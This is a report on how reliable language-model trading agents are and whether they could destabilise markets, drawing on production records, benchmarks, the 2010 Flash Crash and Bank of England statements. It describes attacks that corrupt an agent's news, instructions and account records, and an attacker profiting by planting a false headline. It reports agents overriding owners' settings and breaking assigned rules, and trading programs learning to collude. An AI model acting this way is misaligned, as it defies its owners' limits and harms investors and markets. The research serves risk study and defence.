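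AI agents can fail silently too. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a message-fault experiment in which 21% of failures gave no immediate signal. To catch these, a firm needs to check for errors even when everything appears normal. Two Sigma could have restricted who could change a model's settings and compared the settings in use with the approved version every day. It could also have measured how closely the forecasts of supposedly different models matched. The indictment alleges that when the firm uncovered the scheme, Wu made further changes to hide the earlier ones, so the approved settings and the log of changes would have to be stored where the models' developers could not edit them.

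## How reliable are language-model trading agents?

A reliable trading agent makes sensible decisions from the information it receives and stays within its owner's limits, even when that information is wrong. A few weeks of profit is weak evidence that an agent does either, so the most useful studies also record how much the agents bet, how they reacted to false information and how often they broke their instructions.

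### From a price to an order

*Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviews 185 studies and describes a common cycle in which an agent takes in market information, consults its memory, reasons, places an order and uses the result in its next decision.

Suppose an agent manages about $10,000, including 40 shares that it bought at $50. Every four hours, software collects the account's holdings, recent headlines and the latest price, now $47, and puts them into a prompt with the owner's instructions. The language model writes out its reasoning. A headline reports a product delay, but the price has already fallen by 6%, and the owner allows up to a quarter of the money in one stock. The model decides to buy ten more shares and writes the order in a fixed format. Ordinary software sends the order to the broker, which buys the shares at $47.05, and then updates the record to 50 shares.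 The agent may also save a note for the next cycle.

The language model only reasons and chooses which order to place, but a false headline or an outdated record can still spoil the result.

### What happened when thousands of agents traded

Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) present an unusually large record of language-model trading agents in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*. They work at DX Research Group, which built and runs the two systems they describe.

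In the first system, users put real ether, a cryptocurrency, into 3,505 accounts. Each account had an agent that traded for 21 days in February and March 2026, and all the agents used the same language model, Qwen3-235B. About every five minutes, an agent could buy, sell or wait. It chose among 12 memecoins, which are cryptocurrencies that usually start as jokes and have no business behind them.

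The median account lost 50.8% of its starting value, and only 16.2% of accounts made a profit. Yet users withdrew 92% of the ether they deposited in total, so the overall percentage loss was much smaller than the median account's. Barton and colleagues don't explain the gap, but a few large accounts that did well or hardly traded could produce it.

The rules of the system made profit difficult for any trader. Each swap of one token for another cost 2.3%. An account that swaps its whole balance *n* times keeps only

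(1 − 0.023)ⁿ

of its value if prices stay still, which is about half after 30 swaps. The accounts averaged about 86 blockchain transactions each, although many of these probably involved only part of the balance. The system was also a tournament that periodically eliminated the weakest token, which presumably hurt anyone still holding it. Without a group of people or random traders under the same rules, nobody can tell how much of the loss came from the agents' decisions.

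The second system gives better evidence of how the agents behave, though less of its money was real. Between June and August 2026, users created more than 500 agents to trade perpetual futures on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange. These contracts track the price of an asset, have no expiry date and let a trader take a position larger than the money put down. Most accounts were paper accounts, in which the agents traded an imaginary $10,000 at live prices. A few users also traded small sums of real money. Most of the active agents used a newer model, Qwen3.7-plus.

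Applying the same fee to every trade, Barton and colleagues found that this fleet lost $217,000 between 8 June and 26 July. Without fees, it would still have lost $148,000. No user was in profit in mid-July.

The agents also did worse than human retail traders on the same exchange. Over four days in August, 41% of the agents' completed trades made money, compared with 50% of the retail traders'. Over a week, 15% of the agents and 53% of the retail accounts made a profit. Both groups typically held a position for about two hours, but the agents took on roughly four times as much exposure relative to the size of their accounts.

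This comparison covers only a few days, in which about 78% of the agents' new positions were bets on rising prices, against 60% for the retail traders. A small fall in the market would have been enough to put the agents behind. The retail sample also came from the exchange's leaderboard, which may favour successful traders. The comparison shows that these agents had no obvious advantage, but not precisely how much worse they were.

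### The same leverage in calm and wild markets

The agents' clearest weakness was how they sized their bets. With 5× leverage, a trader puts down $1,000 to take a $5,000 position. If the price moves about 20% the wrong way, the trader loses the $1,000, so the exchange closes the position shortly before that point, which traders call liquidation. A careful trader uses less leverage when prices swing widely, because a 20% move is then more likely.

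Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions into six equal groups by how much the price had moved from hour to hour the previous day. The agents' median leverage was 5.0× in every group.

| Market before the trade | Typical hourly move | Median leverage | Share liquidated | Median return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calmest sixth | 0.31% | 5.0× | 0.7% | −0.11% |
| Second | 0.49% | 5.0× | 2.2% | −0.34% |
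| Third | 0.70% | 5.0× | 4.6% | −0.45% |
| Fourth | 0.94% | 5.0× | 3.9% | −0.49% |
| Fifth | 1.22% | 5.0× | 3.6% | −0.55% |
| Wildest sixth | 1.75% | 5.0× | 4.3% | −0.98% |

If hourly moves are independent, a typical daily move is √24, or about 4.9, times the hourly one, which gives 1.5% in the calmest group of markets and 8.6% in the wildest. A 20% move is then about 13 times the typical daily move in the calmest markets but only 2.3 times in the wildest. An agent that used 5× leverage in the calmest markets would have needed less than 1× in the wildest to keep the same margin of safety.

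Liquidations ended only 205 of the 6,400 positions (3.2%) but accounted for 74% of the money lost on losing trades. Of the 205, 128 came from agents whose owners had told them to follow momentum, which means buying what has recently risen, and had set the trading-frequency control to its maximum. These agents held only about 11% of the positions, so the exchange liquidated roughly 18% of their positions, compared with 1.4% of all the others. Momentum agents on lower frequency settings had 411 positions and no liquidations.

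Barton and colleagues conclude that the danger came more from users' choices when setting up the agents than from bad decisions along the way. That fits the numbers, although users who pick the highest frequency may also write more aggressive instructions. Their conclusion also means that an owner can create most of the risk before the first trade, when there is plenty of time for a check.

Barton and colleagues changed the prompt to make the agents more careful, but the agents did not reduce their leverage. The new prompt required each agent to calculate and state its liquidation distance, the price move that would trigger liquidation, before it opened a position. The agents did so in only 45% of cases, and they chose the same position sizes whether or not they stated the distance. The exchange liquidated 5.8% of the positions for which the agent had stated the distance and 1.2% of the others.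 Stating the distance probably didn't cause the extra liquidations. The researchers suggest that agents were more likely to state it when they were about to trade aggressively.

Barton and colleagues compared the same positions with and without a fixed rule that closes a trade after a 2% loss or a 4% gain. The rule improved the result by an average of 0.39% per position, mostly by preventing liquidations, but the agents still lost money overall, even with the best exit rule tested. The safeguard also failed in one 48-hour period, when a software quota left 24 of 35 new positions without their protective orders.

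The agents did not always follow their owners' current wishes either. In the second system, written instructions often overrode the frequency setting, so agents traded far more than their owners had chosen. One agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy its owner had deleted, and was still citing that strategy three weeks later.

Several of these figures probably understate the danger, because the simulated accounts filled every order at the current price and liquidated positions roughly twice as late as the real exchange would have. The authors operate the platform they studied, so they had little reason to invent losses on it, and they disclose that they retracted three earlier findings. But outsiders can see only summary data, and the authors also build the remedy they favour, which is better software around the model.

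A stronger model might not have helped much. The group replayed 416 recorded situations with three models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions. Fable 5 was more consistent than the two Qwen models. When the researchers removed the option of doing nothing and repeated each situation three times, Fable 5 changed its choice of asset or direction in 35% of cases, compared with 90% to 95% for the Qwen models. The changes had no measurable cost, but an owner who watches an agent make one sensible trade can't assume it would make the same trade again in the same situation.

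### Disturbing one part at a time

The agents in the DX record had mostly correct information. In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when someone corrupts an agent's information. They divided a trading agent into four components: market intelligence (prices and news), strategy formulation, handling of the portfolio and its records, and trade execution. They disturbed one component at a time and compared the results with an undisturbed run.

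Each agent started with $5,000 and traded about 100 large American technology and growth stocks in a replay of one month of real prices. The agents were either adaptive, deciding for themselves which tools to use and when, or procedural, always going through the same stages of analysis, decision and order.

| Component | Disturbance | Adaptive agent's return | Procedural agent's return |
|---|---|---|---|
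| Market intelligence | Fake news about real companies | 11.59% → 5.26% | 5.83% with fake news; no matching clean run |
| Strategy formulation | Altered instructions that reverse the meaning of market signals | 7.81% → 0.89% | 0.91% → 0.57% |
| Portfolio records | Invented transactions in the saved history | 7.81% → 1.88% | 0.99% → −0.17% |
| Portfolio records | False report of current holdings | 7.81% → 9.83% | 0.91% → −61.02% |

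The altered instructions changed the adaptive agent's behaviour more than its return suggests. It made 391 trades instead of 47, and at one point it had almost all its money in a single stock. The procedural agent kept trading at about its usual rate, presumably because its fixed stages limited how much its behaviour could change.

In another attack on market intelligence, the researchers replaced the tool that supplied prices and news. The false data showed Microsoft and Apple losing about 60% of their value in a day and recovering the next. The agent spent 78% of its cash on the apparently cheap shares, then sold everything after the recovery. On the third day, it did nothing because it still counted the Apple shares it had just sold among its holdings.

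The worst loss came from very simple false data. Whenever the procedural agent checked its holdings of certain stocks, the altered software showed that it still owned some, so it kept selling. The test allowed short selling, in which a trader sells borrowed shares and must buy them back later, and the agent built up a large bet on falling prices while the market rose. It ended with less than $2,000 of the $5,000.

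The adaptive agent received the opposite false information, that it owned none of a stock, and kept buying. The stock rose, so the agent earned more than in the clean run, and anyone judging it by its return would have concluded that the faulty agent was better.

An attacker who can alter an agent's view of its own account has already broken deep into the system. Yan and colleagues therefore show how bad the damage could be, but not how likely it is. They also left out fees and the difference between expected and actual prices, and their main results don't include a separate attack on trade execution.

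The same failure can happen without an attacker. *LIVEMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent based on Gemini 3.1 Pro that placed a trade and then checked its account, where the record lagged and still showed the old holdings. The agent concluded that the trade was delayed and placed it again several times. The paper attributes the problem to its simulator and excludes the whole run from its results. Excluding the run is reasonable in a comparison of models, but it removes a failure that matters to an owner, since real account records can lag too. Knight Capital's rule-based router also kept trading because it did not register that its orders were complete.

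### What the academic designs leave out

An agent with a false view of its account can do only limited damage if something outside the model blocks its orders. Wang and Saxena checked for such controls in the 15 academic designs described earlier, using a rating scheme called FARSIGHT. The scheme covers robustness, such as whether a design can contain losses in a crash, and security, such as whether a design verifies the news it uses. Two reviewers rated each design based on the paper describing it. They gave no credit in 39 of 60 robustness ratings and full credit in none. None of the papers describes an agent that both records where its news came from and confirms it with a second source.

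Seven of the designs have published code, and none of it enforces a stop-loss or a position limit outside the language model. A stop-loss is an instruction to sell once a loss reaches a set level. In TradingAgents, the stop-loss is just a number that the model writes in its report. FinAgent's code contains a strategy with a stop-loss, but the program never runs it. QuantAgent's paper describes a stop-loss and a separate agent that monitors risk, but the released code has neither.

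The ratings involve some judgement. When Wang and Saxena had a language model rate the same papers, its ratings differed from the human reviewers' on 53% of the individual judgements. The finding about missing limits is firmer because it is based on the code. A language model examined each release three times, and the researchers also ran a conventional search for risk limits.

They then tested how GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash respond to false news. Each model managed 300 shares and was given 108 market situations, three times each. Half of the situations included an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts. DeepSeek and Gemini sold in all of these cases. Luna sold in 77% of them and never traded without the report. When the models sold, they sold all or nearly all of their shares.

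The models also received hoaxes that had moved real markets. All three models sold everything in response to the fake Emulex press release from 2000. But when given a false tweet from the Associated Press's hacked account in 2013 or a fake report of an explosion at the Pentagon in 2023, Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions, usually explaining that the news needed confirmation.

When the 2013 tweet named Barack Obama, as the original did, Gemini sold in 28% of cases and often recognised the hoax. When the researchers replaced his name with "the President", it sold in 96%. Its caution with the original wording seems to have come from recalling the event rather than judging whether the claim was plausible, which would not help against a new hoax.

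The models could not check the story during the test, and Wang and Saxena did not compare them with human traders, some of whom might also sell on news of an investigation. Still, a model that sells everything on one unsourced sentence needs either a second source or a limit on how much it can sell at once. The researchers used a simulated market to study a separate problem, what happens when many agents react to the same headline.

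### Do commercial products have the same gaps?

Developers copy the academic designs, but it is unclear how often the copies trade real money. TradingAgents has more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but a star is only a bookmark and doesn't show whether someone has connected the program to a brokerage account. Anyone who does connect it could also add limits.

The broker may also impose limits. For example, Robinhood's dedicated accounts cap the customer's total loss regardless of the agent's code, although an agent could still lose everything in the account.

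But a control in a commercial product may not work. DX's second system could attach protective orders to its positions, but most new positions in one two-day period had none. The FARSIGHT audit is therefore good evidence of what a developer gets by copying academic code, but weak evidence of what brokers and investment firms run. To find that out, an independent tester would have to send a product false prices, oversized orders and outdated account records, and see which orders reached the market.

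### The case for the agents

The favourable evidence comes mainly from live benchmarks, in which agents trade imaginary money at current prices. These tests have an important advantage over replays of old data because a model can't have learned the outcome during training.

Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025) introduced Agent Market Arena in *When Agents Trade*. In August and September 2025, four agent designs made one decision a day about bitcoin, ether, Tesla and the drug company BioMarin. The researchers ran each design with five language models, all of which are now old. One of the best results came from a simple agent with a memory, which used GPT-4.1 and gained 40.83% on Tesla. An investor who bought and held the shares would have gained more, 46.88%, but with a largest fall from a peak of 6.34%, compared with 4.38% for the agent.

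Qian and colleagues tested 20 combinations of agent and model on each of four assets. Only 23 of the 80 results beat buying and holding, which doesn't support their conclusion that agents consistently outperform it. Sixteen of those 23 were on BioMarin, whose shares fell, and an agent can beat a falling share just by staying out of the market. No combination beat buying and holding on Tesla, where one agent lost 38.72% while the shares rose by almost half.

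The benchmark results also showed that changing the agent's design affected returns more than changing its language model did. This fits the DX finding that settings and surrounding software influenced behaviour more than the model's reasoning did.

The LiveMACE results of Zhao and colleagues are more recent and more encouraging. Between 13 April and 13 May 2026, agents based on five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, traded six cryptocurrencies and 17 American stocks. They made decisions every four hours, in several set-ups. Of the 23 valid runs, 21 made money, and the best gained 7.79%. In the set-up with written trading rules, no agent's portfolio fell more than 5.7% from its peak. Giving the agents a lasting memory reduced their worst losses with all five models. Buying and holding also made money that month, so some of the gains came from the rising market, but the results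 show that agents can trade for weeks without a disaster.

The same benchmark shows why an owner shouldn't rely on written rules alone. Zhao and colleagues gave the agents "hard" rules, such as a maximum leverage and a maximum share of the portfolio in one asset, but these were instructions to the model, not hard limits in the sense used here. Qwen3-Max obeyed all of them in 61% of decision rounds, the lowest share of any agent, and Gemini in 89%, the highest. An agent that makes a decision every four hours goes through about 180 rounds a month, so even Gemini would break a rule in about 20 of them. Many of the violations happened because the agent miscalculated how much of an asset it would hold after the trade, a calculation that ordinary code can do reliably.

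Profit was not a reliable indicator of whether an agent followed the rules. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4 earned almost the same return (5.77% and 5.74%), but DeepSeek obeyed the hard rules in 88% of rounds and GPT-5.4 in only 68%.

Published returns can also be higher than what an agent's owner would earn. Xia and colleagues found that only 47 of the 80 studies that tested complete trading systems stated their trading-cost assumptions. An agent that gains 0.1% per trade before costs loses money if each trade costs 0.2%.

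### Why a good month proves little

Some ways of trading produce small, steady gains and an occasional very large loss. Suppose an agent gains 1% in most months but has a 2% chance each month of losing 60%. Its average monthly result is

0.98 × 1% − 0.02 × 60% = −0.22%,

so it loses money in the long run. Yet a one-month test has a 98% chance of showing a profit, and a full year has a 78% chance of passing without the large loss. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, a tester would need to watch for 149 months, or more than 12 years.

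Running many agents at once doesn't solve the problem. If 23 agents trade in the same calm month, none of them shows how it would behave in a crash. Barton and colleagues similarly note that trades on the same day in their data share the same market, so treating each one as independent makes the results look about two and a half times as precise as they are.

Luck also has a large effect over short periods. In the DX fleet, agents with identical instructions had different results when their schedules differed by 15 minutes. For example, one lost $88 while another gained $21. In LiveMACE, the agents' ranking by return kept changing during the month. With one set-up, pairs of agents swapped places 21 times, while their ranking by tool-use skill never changed.

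These objections also apply to bad results. The 21-day loss in the memecoin tournament doesn't prove that language-model agents will always lose money, any more than a good month in LiveMACE proves they are safe.

An owner can learn more from a short test by counting errors instead of profits, because every decision then provides evidence. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 11% of its rounds, about the lowest rate in LiveMACE. If the violations are independent, the chance of seeing none in five days, or 30 rounds, is 0.89³⁰, about 3%. A tester can also feed the agent a false headline or an outdated account record instead of waiting years for such rare conditions to occur.

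## Can many trading agents destabilise a market?

Thousands of agents making the same trade at the same moment might move the price of a large company's shares, even though one agent with a small account can't. The change in price could then cause more trades of the same kind. The evidence that language-model agents would do this comes mostly from simulations, but older trading programs were involved in at least one real crash that worked in a similar way.

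### How selling feeds on itself

Suppose many customers let agents manage their shares in the same company. The agents use similar language models and read the same news service. When a headline reports an investigation into the company's accounts, most of them sell. Their orders fill all the bids at the current price, so later sellers have to accept less. When the remaining agents next check the market, they see both a bad headline and a falling price, and some of them sell too.

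Let *g* be the further fall, in percentage points, that the agents cause by reacting to a fall of one point. An initial fall of *x* then grows to

*x* + *gx* + *g*²*x* + … = *x* / (1 − *g*),

as long as *g* is less than 1. If *g* is 0.4, an initial fall of 2% becomes 3.3%. If twice as many agents take part and *g* doubles to 0.8, it becomes 10%, so doubling the number of agents triples the fall. If *g* is 1 or more, prices keep falling until the agents have nothing left to sell, other investors start buying, or someone stops the trading.

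In a real market, *g* would change from minute to minute as buyers came and went. The formula is too simple to predict a crash, but it shows why a market can seem calm as agents become more common and then react violently to a modest shock.

### Herding, forced selling and collusion

Herding means that many market participants take the same action at about the same time. Sometimes they are right to do so. If a company has falsified its accounts, most investors have good reason to sell. Herding does harm when the belief behind it is wrong, or when so many participants sell at once that the price falls much further than the news justifies.

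Forced selling happens when a rule or a lender requires an investor to sell, whatever the investor thinks of the shares. For example, a fund that promises twice the daily return of the stock market might have $100 million of its investors' money and hold $200 million of shares. If the shares fall by 10%, the fund's holdings are worth $180 million and its investors' money has shrunk to $80 million. The fund should now hold only $160 million of shares, so it must sell $20 million into a falling market.

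This can happen without AI. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) describes how funds of this type can amplify falls in share prices, citing recent swings in South Korea. It also reports that when AI companies' shares fell sharply after the American midterm elections, hedge funds amplified the fall by reducing their borrowing. Agents that trade with borrowed money can also be forced to sell, as the liquidations in the DX record show.

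Collusion means competitors hold back from competing so that they all earn more at other people's expense. Trading programs might learn to do this by trial and error, without instruction or communication. This would probably worsen prices for everyone else rather than cause a crash.

These problems need different remedies. Checking a headline against a second source can prevent herding on a hoax, but it won't help an investor whose lender demands repayment. Limits on borrowing would help that investor but do little to stop collusion.

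### How alike are the models?

Herding is less likely if agents make different mistakes, because one agent's unwise sale can offset another's unwise purchase. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tested how much the mistakes of language models differ. They gave seven models the same 64 trading situations, which varied in the gap between a share's price and its true value, the recent price trend, the volatility and the views of analysts. They then removed the part of each trade explained by the gap between price and value, and measured how similar the remaining parts were.

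If this remaining part has variance σ² for each model, and the average correlation between two models is ρ, then the variance of the average across *N* models is

(1 − ρ)σ² / *N* + ρσ².

Adding models shrinks the first term towards zero but leaves the second unchanged. In the experiment, the variance was 0.021 for a single model and could not fall below 0.010 however many models were used. Adding models could therefore remove only about half of the variance.

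Models that scored higher on general tests of knowledge and reasoning also behaved more alike. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference, so an investor may gain little diversity by buying from several suppliers.

There are two reasons for caution. The 21 pairs in the comparison came from only seven models, so they contain less independent evidence than the statistical test assumes. The measure also counts sensible agreement as correlation. Two models that both give some weight to a price trend will look alike, even if this is a reasonable way to trade.

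Wang and Saxena cite a more extreme result from a prediction market, in which ten language-model forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. If this equivalence is based on the variance of their average, the formula implies a correlation of about 0.68 between any two of them. Four hundred such forecasters would then be equivalent to only about 1.5.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

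On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index of large companies was about 9% below the previous day's close. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American futures markets, reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The trading programs of the time were conventional algorithms, not language-model agents.

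Prices had already been falling that day, and there were fewer buyers than usual. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. The company's program was set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of the same size had taken the company more than five hours.

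High-frequency traders were among the first to buy the contracts. These firms hold positions only briefly, so they soon began to sell, often to one another. Their trades raised the volume, and the fund company's program responded by selling faster, even though few of the buyers intended to keep the contracts. In 14 seconds shortly after 2:45, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the total volume, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200.

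At 2:45:28, a circuit breaker stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. A circuit breaker is an automatic pause triggered when a measure such as a price move passes a set level. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise. The pause gave buyers a chance to return, though it was too short for most people to work out what was happening.

Many individual shares continued to fall. Trading firms had programmed their systems to pause automatically when prices moved unusually far. Each pause was sensible for the firm, but together the pauses removed many of the remaining buyers. Some shares briefly traded for a cent. Exchanges and regulators later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those just before the crash.

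*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) examined account-level records of E-mini trading and found that high-frequency traders did not change their usual trading pattern when prices fell. An earlier version of the paper concluded that these traders did not trigger the crash but made the price swings worse. This matters for AI agents because it suggests that programs can worsen a crash while working as their owners intended.

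The importance of the large sale is still disputed. The fund company had sold only about 35,000 contracts by the time of the pause, and it sold the rest while prices were recovering. The same program therefore had very different effects depending on who else was buying. Wang and Saxena cite a simulation that supports the leading explanation of the crash, but a simulation can show only that an explanation is plausible.

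In 2015, American authorities also charged Navinder Sarao, a trader based near London, with placing large orders that he intended to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty the following year. The regulators' 2010 report had not mentioned him, and researchers disagree about how much his orders contributed.

### A simulated market with 400 agents

Wang and Saxena tested whether language-model agents could cause or deepen such a crash. They simulated a market in which hundreds of agents made decisions the same way as the three models in the headline test described earlier.

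In one experiment, trading agents received a single fake headline. With 400 agents, the market crashed in every run. Each agent sold its whole position in one order, and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle, so other traders had little time to respond.

Another experiment had no attacker and no false news. It began with a 9.2% fall in price, about as large as the 2010 crash. Adding 400 agents based on a model that sells when prices fall deepened the drop to 17.3%. In the formula above, this corresponds to a *g* of about 0.47.

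The simulation also included the trading pause that American exchanges apply to large stocks, but none of the 300 runs with a fake headline triggered it. Wang and Saxena then tested two controls outside the language model, one that froze orders without waiting for the model and one that enforced hard limits on losses. These removed both the crash after the headline and the extra fall that occurred without an attacker, and the result held in 15 variations of the simulation.

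An attacker could exploit the weakness in the first experiment without breaking into any agent, by betting that the share price would fall and then publishing a convincing lie where many agents would read it. Wang and Saxena also warn that someone who controlled a small fraction of the agents could push down the price of a thinly traded stock and rely on other traders' reactions to lower it further.

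### Would real agents sell like this?

The assumption that agents sell everything at once is plausible. In the headline test, the models sold all or nearly all of their shares whenever they sold. A large investment firm would split up a big order to avoid moving the price, but the owner of a $2,000 account has no reason to. If ordinary code allowed each agent to sell only a quarter of its holding per cycle, the first wave of selling would be a quarter as large, and other investors would have more time to check the story.

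It is more questionable whether the agents would trade at nearly the same time, because their response times range from under a second to several minutes. If 400 agents each placed an order at a random moment over five minutes, the market would receive one every 0.75 seconds on average. News could still bring the orders closer together, especially if a popular service alerted all of its customers' agents at once.

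The number 400 also has no direct real-world equivalent, because the risk depends on how much the agents hold compared with how much other investors are ready to buy. If Robinhood's customers had 150,000 agent accounts, each would need to sell about $27,000 of shares in the same short period to match the $4.1 billion sale of 2010. Smaller companies are more exposed than the market as a whole. If only $2 million of a company's shares trade each day, 2,000 agents selling $1,000 each would match a full day's trading.

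Real agents would probably differ more, since their owners give them different instructions and some models are less likely to act on a doubtful headline. One of the three models in the headline test usually kept its shares when shown two of the historical hoaxes. A market with mixed models would have fewer sellers than one in which every agent acted on the headline.

But different instructions don't guarantee different trades. Users in the DX fleet wrote their own strategies, but most of the agents used the same model, and the agents bet on rising prices more often than human retail traders did. The comparison covers too short a period to prove that the model caused the imbalance, but it suggests that agents with many different owners can still trade mostly in one direction.

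The danger also depends on whether other investors are willing to buy. A fund manager who knows that a headline is false can buy the shares cheaply and slow the fall. In 2010, though, many of the firms that would normally have bought stopped trading. Because willing buyers reduce the danger, a simulation must include a realistic number of them to estimate it accurately.

How well the two controls work also depends on how a firm builds them. A loss limit can block an agent from placing more orders, or it can act as a stop-loss and sell the account's holdings. In a crash, blocking orders reduces selling, while a stop-loss adds to it. A stop-loss that protects one customer can therefore make the market less stable when every customer uses it. If thousands of accounts had a stop-loss at 10%, a 10% fall would force them all to sell.

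The simulation is good evidence that similar agents could cause a crash if they held enough of a stock and acted closely together, but weak evidence of how likely that is today.

### When agreement makes prices better

Similar behaviour can also stabilise a market. Ross and colleagues measured how alike language models were, then had them trade a single asset in a simulated market. The asset's true value began at $100, rose to $120 after about a third of the 100 rounds, and fell to $90 after another third. The other participants were a market maker, which quoted prices at which it would buy and sell, and "noise traders", which traded at random.

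The agents had an estimate of the asset's true value. With all three models tested, the market price stayed closer to the true value as agents replaced more of the noise traders. When every trader was an agent, the average gap between price and value was about $1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini's gap was the smallest because it placed the largest orders in response to a gap.

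These agents had a negative *g* in the earlier formula because they bought when the price fell below the asset's true value, which pushed the price back up. If *g* were −0.5, an initial fall of 2% would shrink to 1.3%.

Ross and colleagues then gave every agent eight pieces of commentary in each round, each containing a claim that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high and an instruction to trade on a lower estimate. Prices became less accurate as the number of agents increased. When agents made up the whole market, the average gap between price and value was five to seven times the baseline.

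The misleading commentary often led the agents to trade in the wrong direction. With ordinary, mixed commentary, every order moved the price towards the true value. With the misleading commentary, only 68% of orders from Gemini 2.0 Flash did so, 54% from Haiku and 42% from Sonnet. Since all the agents read the same false claims, their errors did not cancel out.

Both halves of this experiment are somewhat artificial. Real investors never see a reliable figure for a company's true value, so the good result is probably too favourable. Real news is also rarely unanimous, and the false commentary included instructions on how to trade, so the bad result partly measures how readily the models follow instructions in their input. The second experiment had only three runs per condition, and no real market is close to being run entirely by one model.

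The study helps explain why similar agents might calm one market and disrupt another. Agents with a sound, independent estimate of value can buy when others panic, but those that infer value from headlines and recent prices have little reason to do so. The single-headline experiment by Wang and Saxena shows what can happen when agents rely on headlines and prices. Many retail agents may be closer to this case, because their owners give them news and prices but no separate valuation.

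A better model isn't automatically safer for the market. It may detect a crude hoax that would fool a weaker one. But investors have reason to trust better models with more money, so if the best models all drew the same wrong conclusion from the same persuasive source, the shared error would be larger.

### What older trading programs did for liquidity

The main argument for automated trading is that it usually makes markets more liquid, meaning that investors can trade quickly without moving the price much. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011) studied this by comparing New York Stock Exchange stocks with and without automatic updates of quoted prices, which made algorithmic trading easier. The comparison was possible because the exchange introduced the updates for a few stocks at a time in 2003.

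More algorithmic trading narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices, especially for shares in large companies. If a share's buying price is $50.04 and its selling price is $50.00, an investor who buys and immediately sells 1,000 shares loses $40. Halving the gap saves $20. Over millions of trades, such savings can add up to a large and regular benefit, and a fair comparison has to include both that benefit and the cost of a rare crash.

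The researchers noted that share prices were generally rising during their study, and that the benefit might not extend to more turbulent markets. *High Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements* (Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues, 2018) found that when a single stock moved sharply, high-frequency traders tended to trade against the move, which helped to absorb it. But when several stocks moved sharply at the same time, these traders took more liquidity than they supplied.

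Conventional trading programs can steady prices after an isolated shock but fail to do so when many stocks come under pressure at once. Language-model agents that share a model or news source make such widespread shocks more likely.

It's also unclear whether agents would bring the same benefit in normal times. The older programs narrowed the gap between prices largely by updating their offers very quickly, which language models are too slow to do. Language models might help in other ways, such as by reading company reports that few people have time to study, but the evidence from fast programs doesn't show that they will.

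### Can trading programs learn to collude?

Collusion could harm investors even when the market is calm. Suppose two traders know that a share priced at $100 is really worth $112, and every share they buy raises the price by 4 cents. If they compete and buy 100 shares each, the price rises to $108 and each makes $400. If they collude and buy only 75 each, the price rises to $106 and each makes $450. The people selling to them then get a lower price, and the share price stays further from its true value.

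Each trader has an incentive to cheat. A trader who buys 112 shares while the other still buys 75 earns about $506. Collusion therefore lasts only if something discourages cheating.

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found that simple learning algorithms can overcome this problem. Their simulated traders used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and gradually favours those that earn more. The programs did not communicate, and nobody told them to collude, but they earned more than they would have under competition.

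The programs could reach this result in two ways. In some markets, they learned to trade cautiously and to respond to signs of aggressive trading by trading aggressively for a period themselves. This made it unprofitable to be the first to trade aggressively. In noisier markets, the cause was a flaw in how they learned. A program might stop making aggressive trades altogether after one lost money through bad luck. When every program had this flaw, they all became cautious without retaliating against each other.

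The second route is particularly awkward for regulators because investors would get worse prices, but an investigator would find no secret agreement, nor even a strategy of punishment.

These findings apply to algorithms that learn from very large numbers of repeated trades. A language-model agent normally doesn't retrain itself on its own profits, so it might never learn to collude in the same way. But it could reason from general knowledge that aggressive trading would hurt its profits, or adjust its strategy using notes on past trades. Collusion between simple learning programs in a simulation is a reason to test agents for the same behaviour, but it doesn't show that agents trading today collude.

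### The Bank of England's position

Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, raised concerns about both herding and misaligned incentives in 2024. In *Monsters in the deep?*, he argued that trading programs using deep neural networks could make markets more efficient in good times but also more brittle and correlated. Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* reports that he was also concerned that programs that analyse other people's order flow could learn to amplify shocks. Hall presented these as risks of future systems, not existing ones.

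In October 2025, Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that point, as Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. He returned to the subject on 11 November 2026 in a speech, *Principals and Agents* (Bank of England, *Speeches*, 2026). Jakubowski (2026) reported in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* that Hall warned autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity.

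The Bank has also begun to study the problem through simulations. Breeden's letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), rejected the committee's description of the Bank's approach as "wait and see". Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that the Bank's tests would focus on herding that could worsen sell-offs.

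In her June speech, Breeden said that the Bank was working on simulation methods with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks. One part of this work is Project Logos, which studies language-model agents in a simulated financial market. The partners want to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. The work can also explore remedies, such as giving agents objectives that take account of the public interest, or market-wide controls that limit or stop trading when faulty AI models cause a crash.

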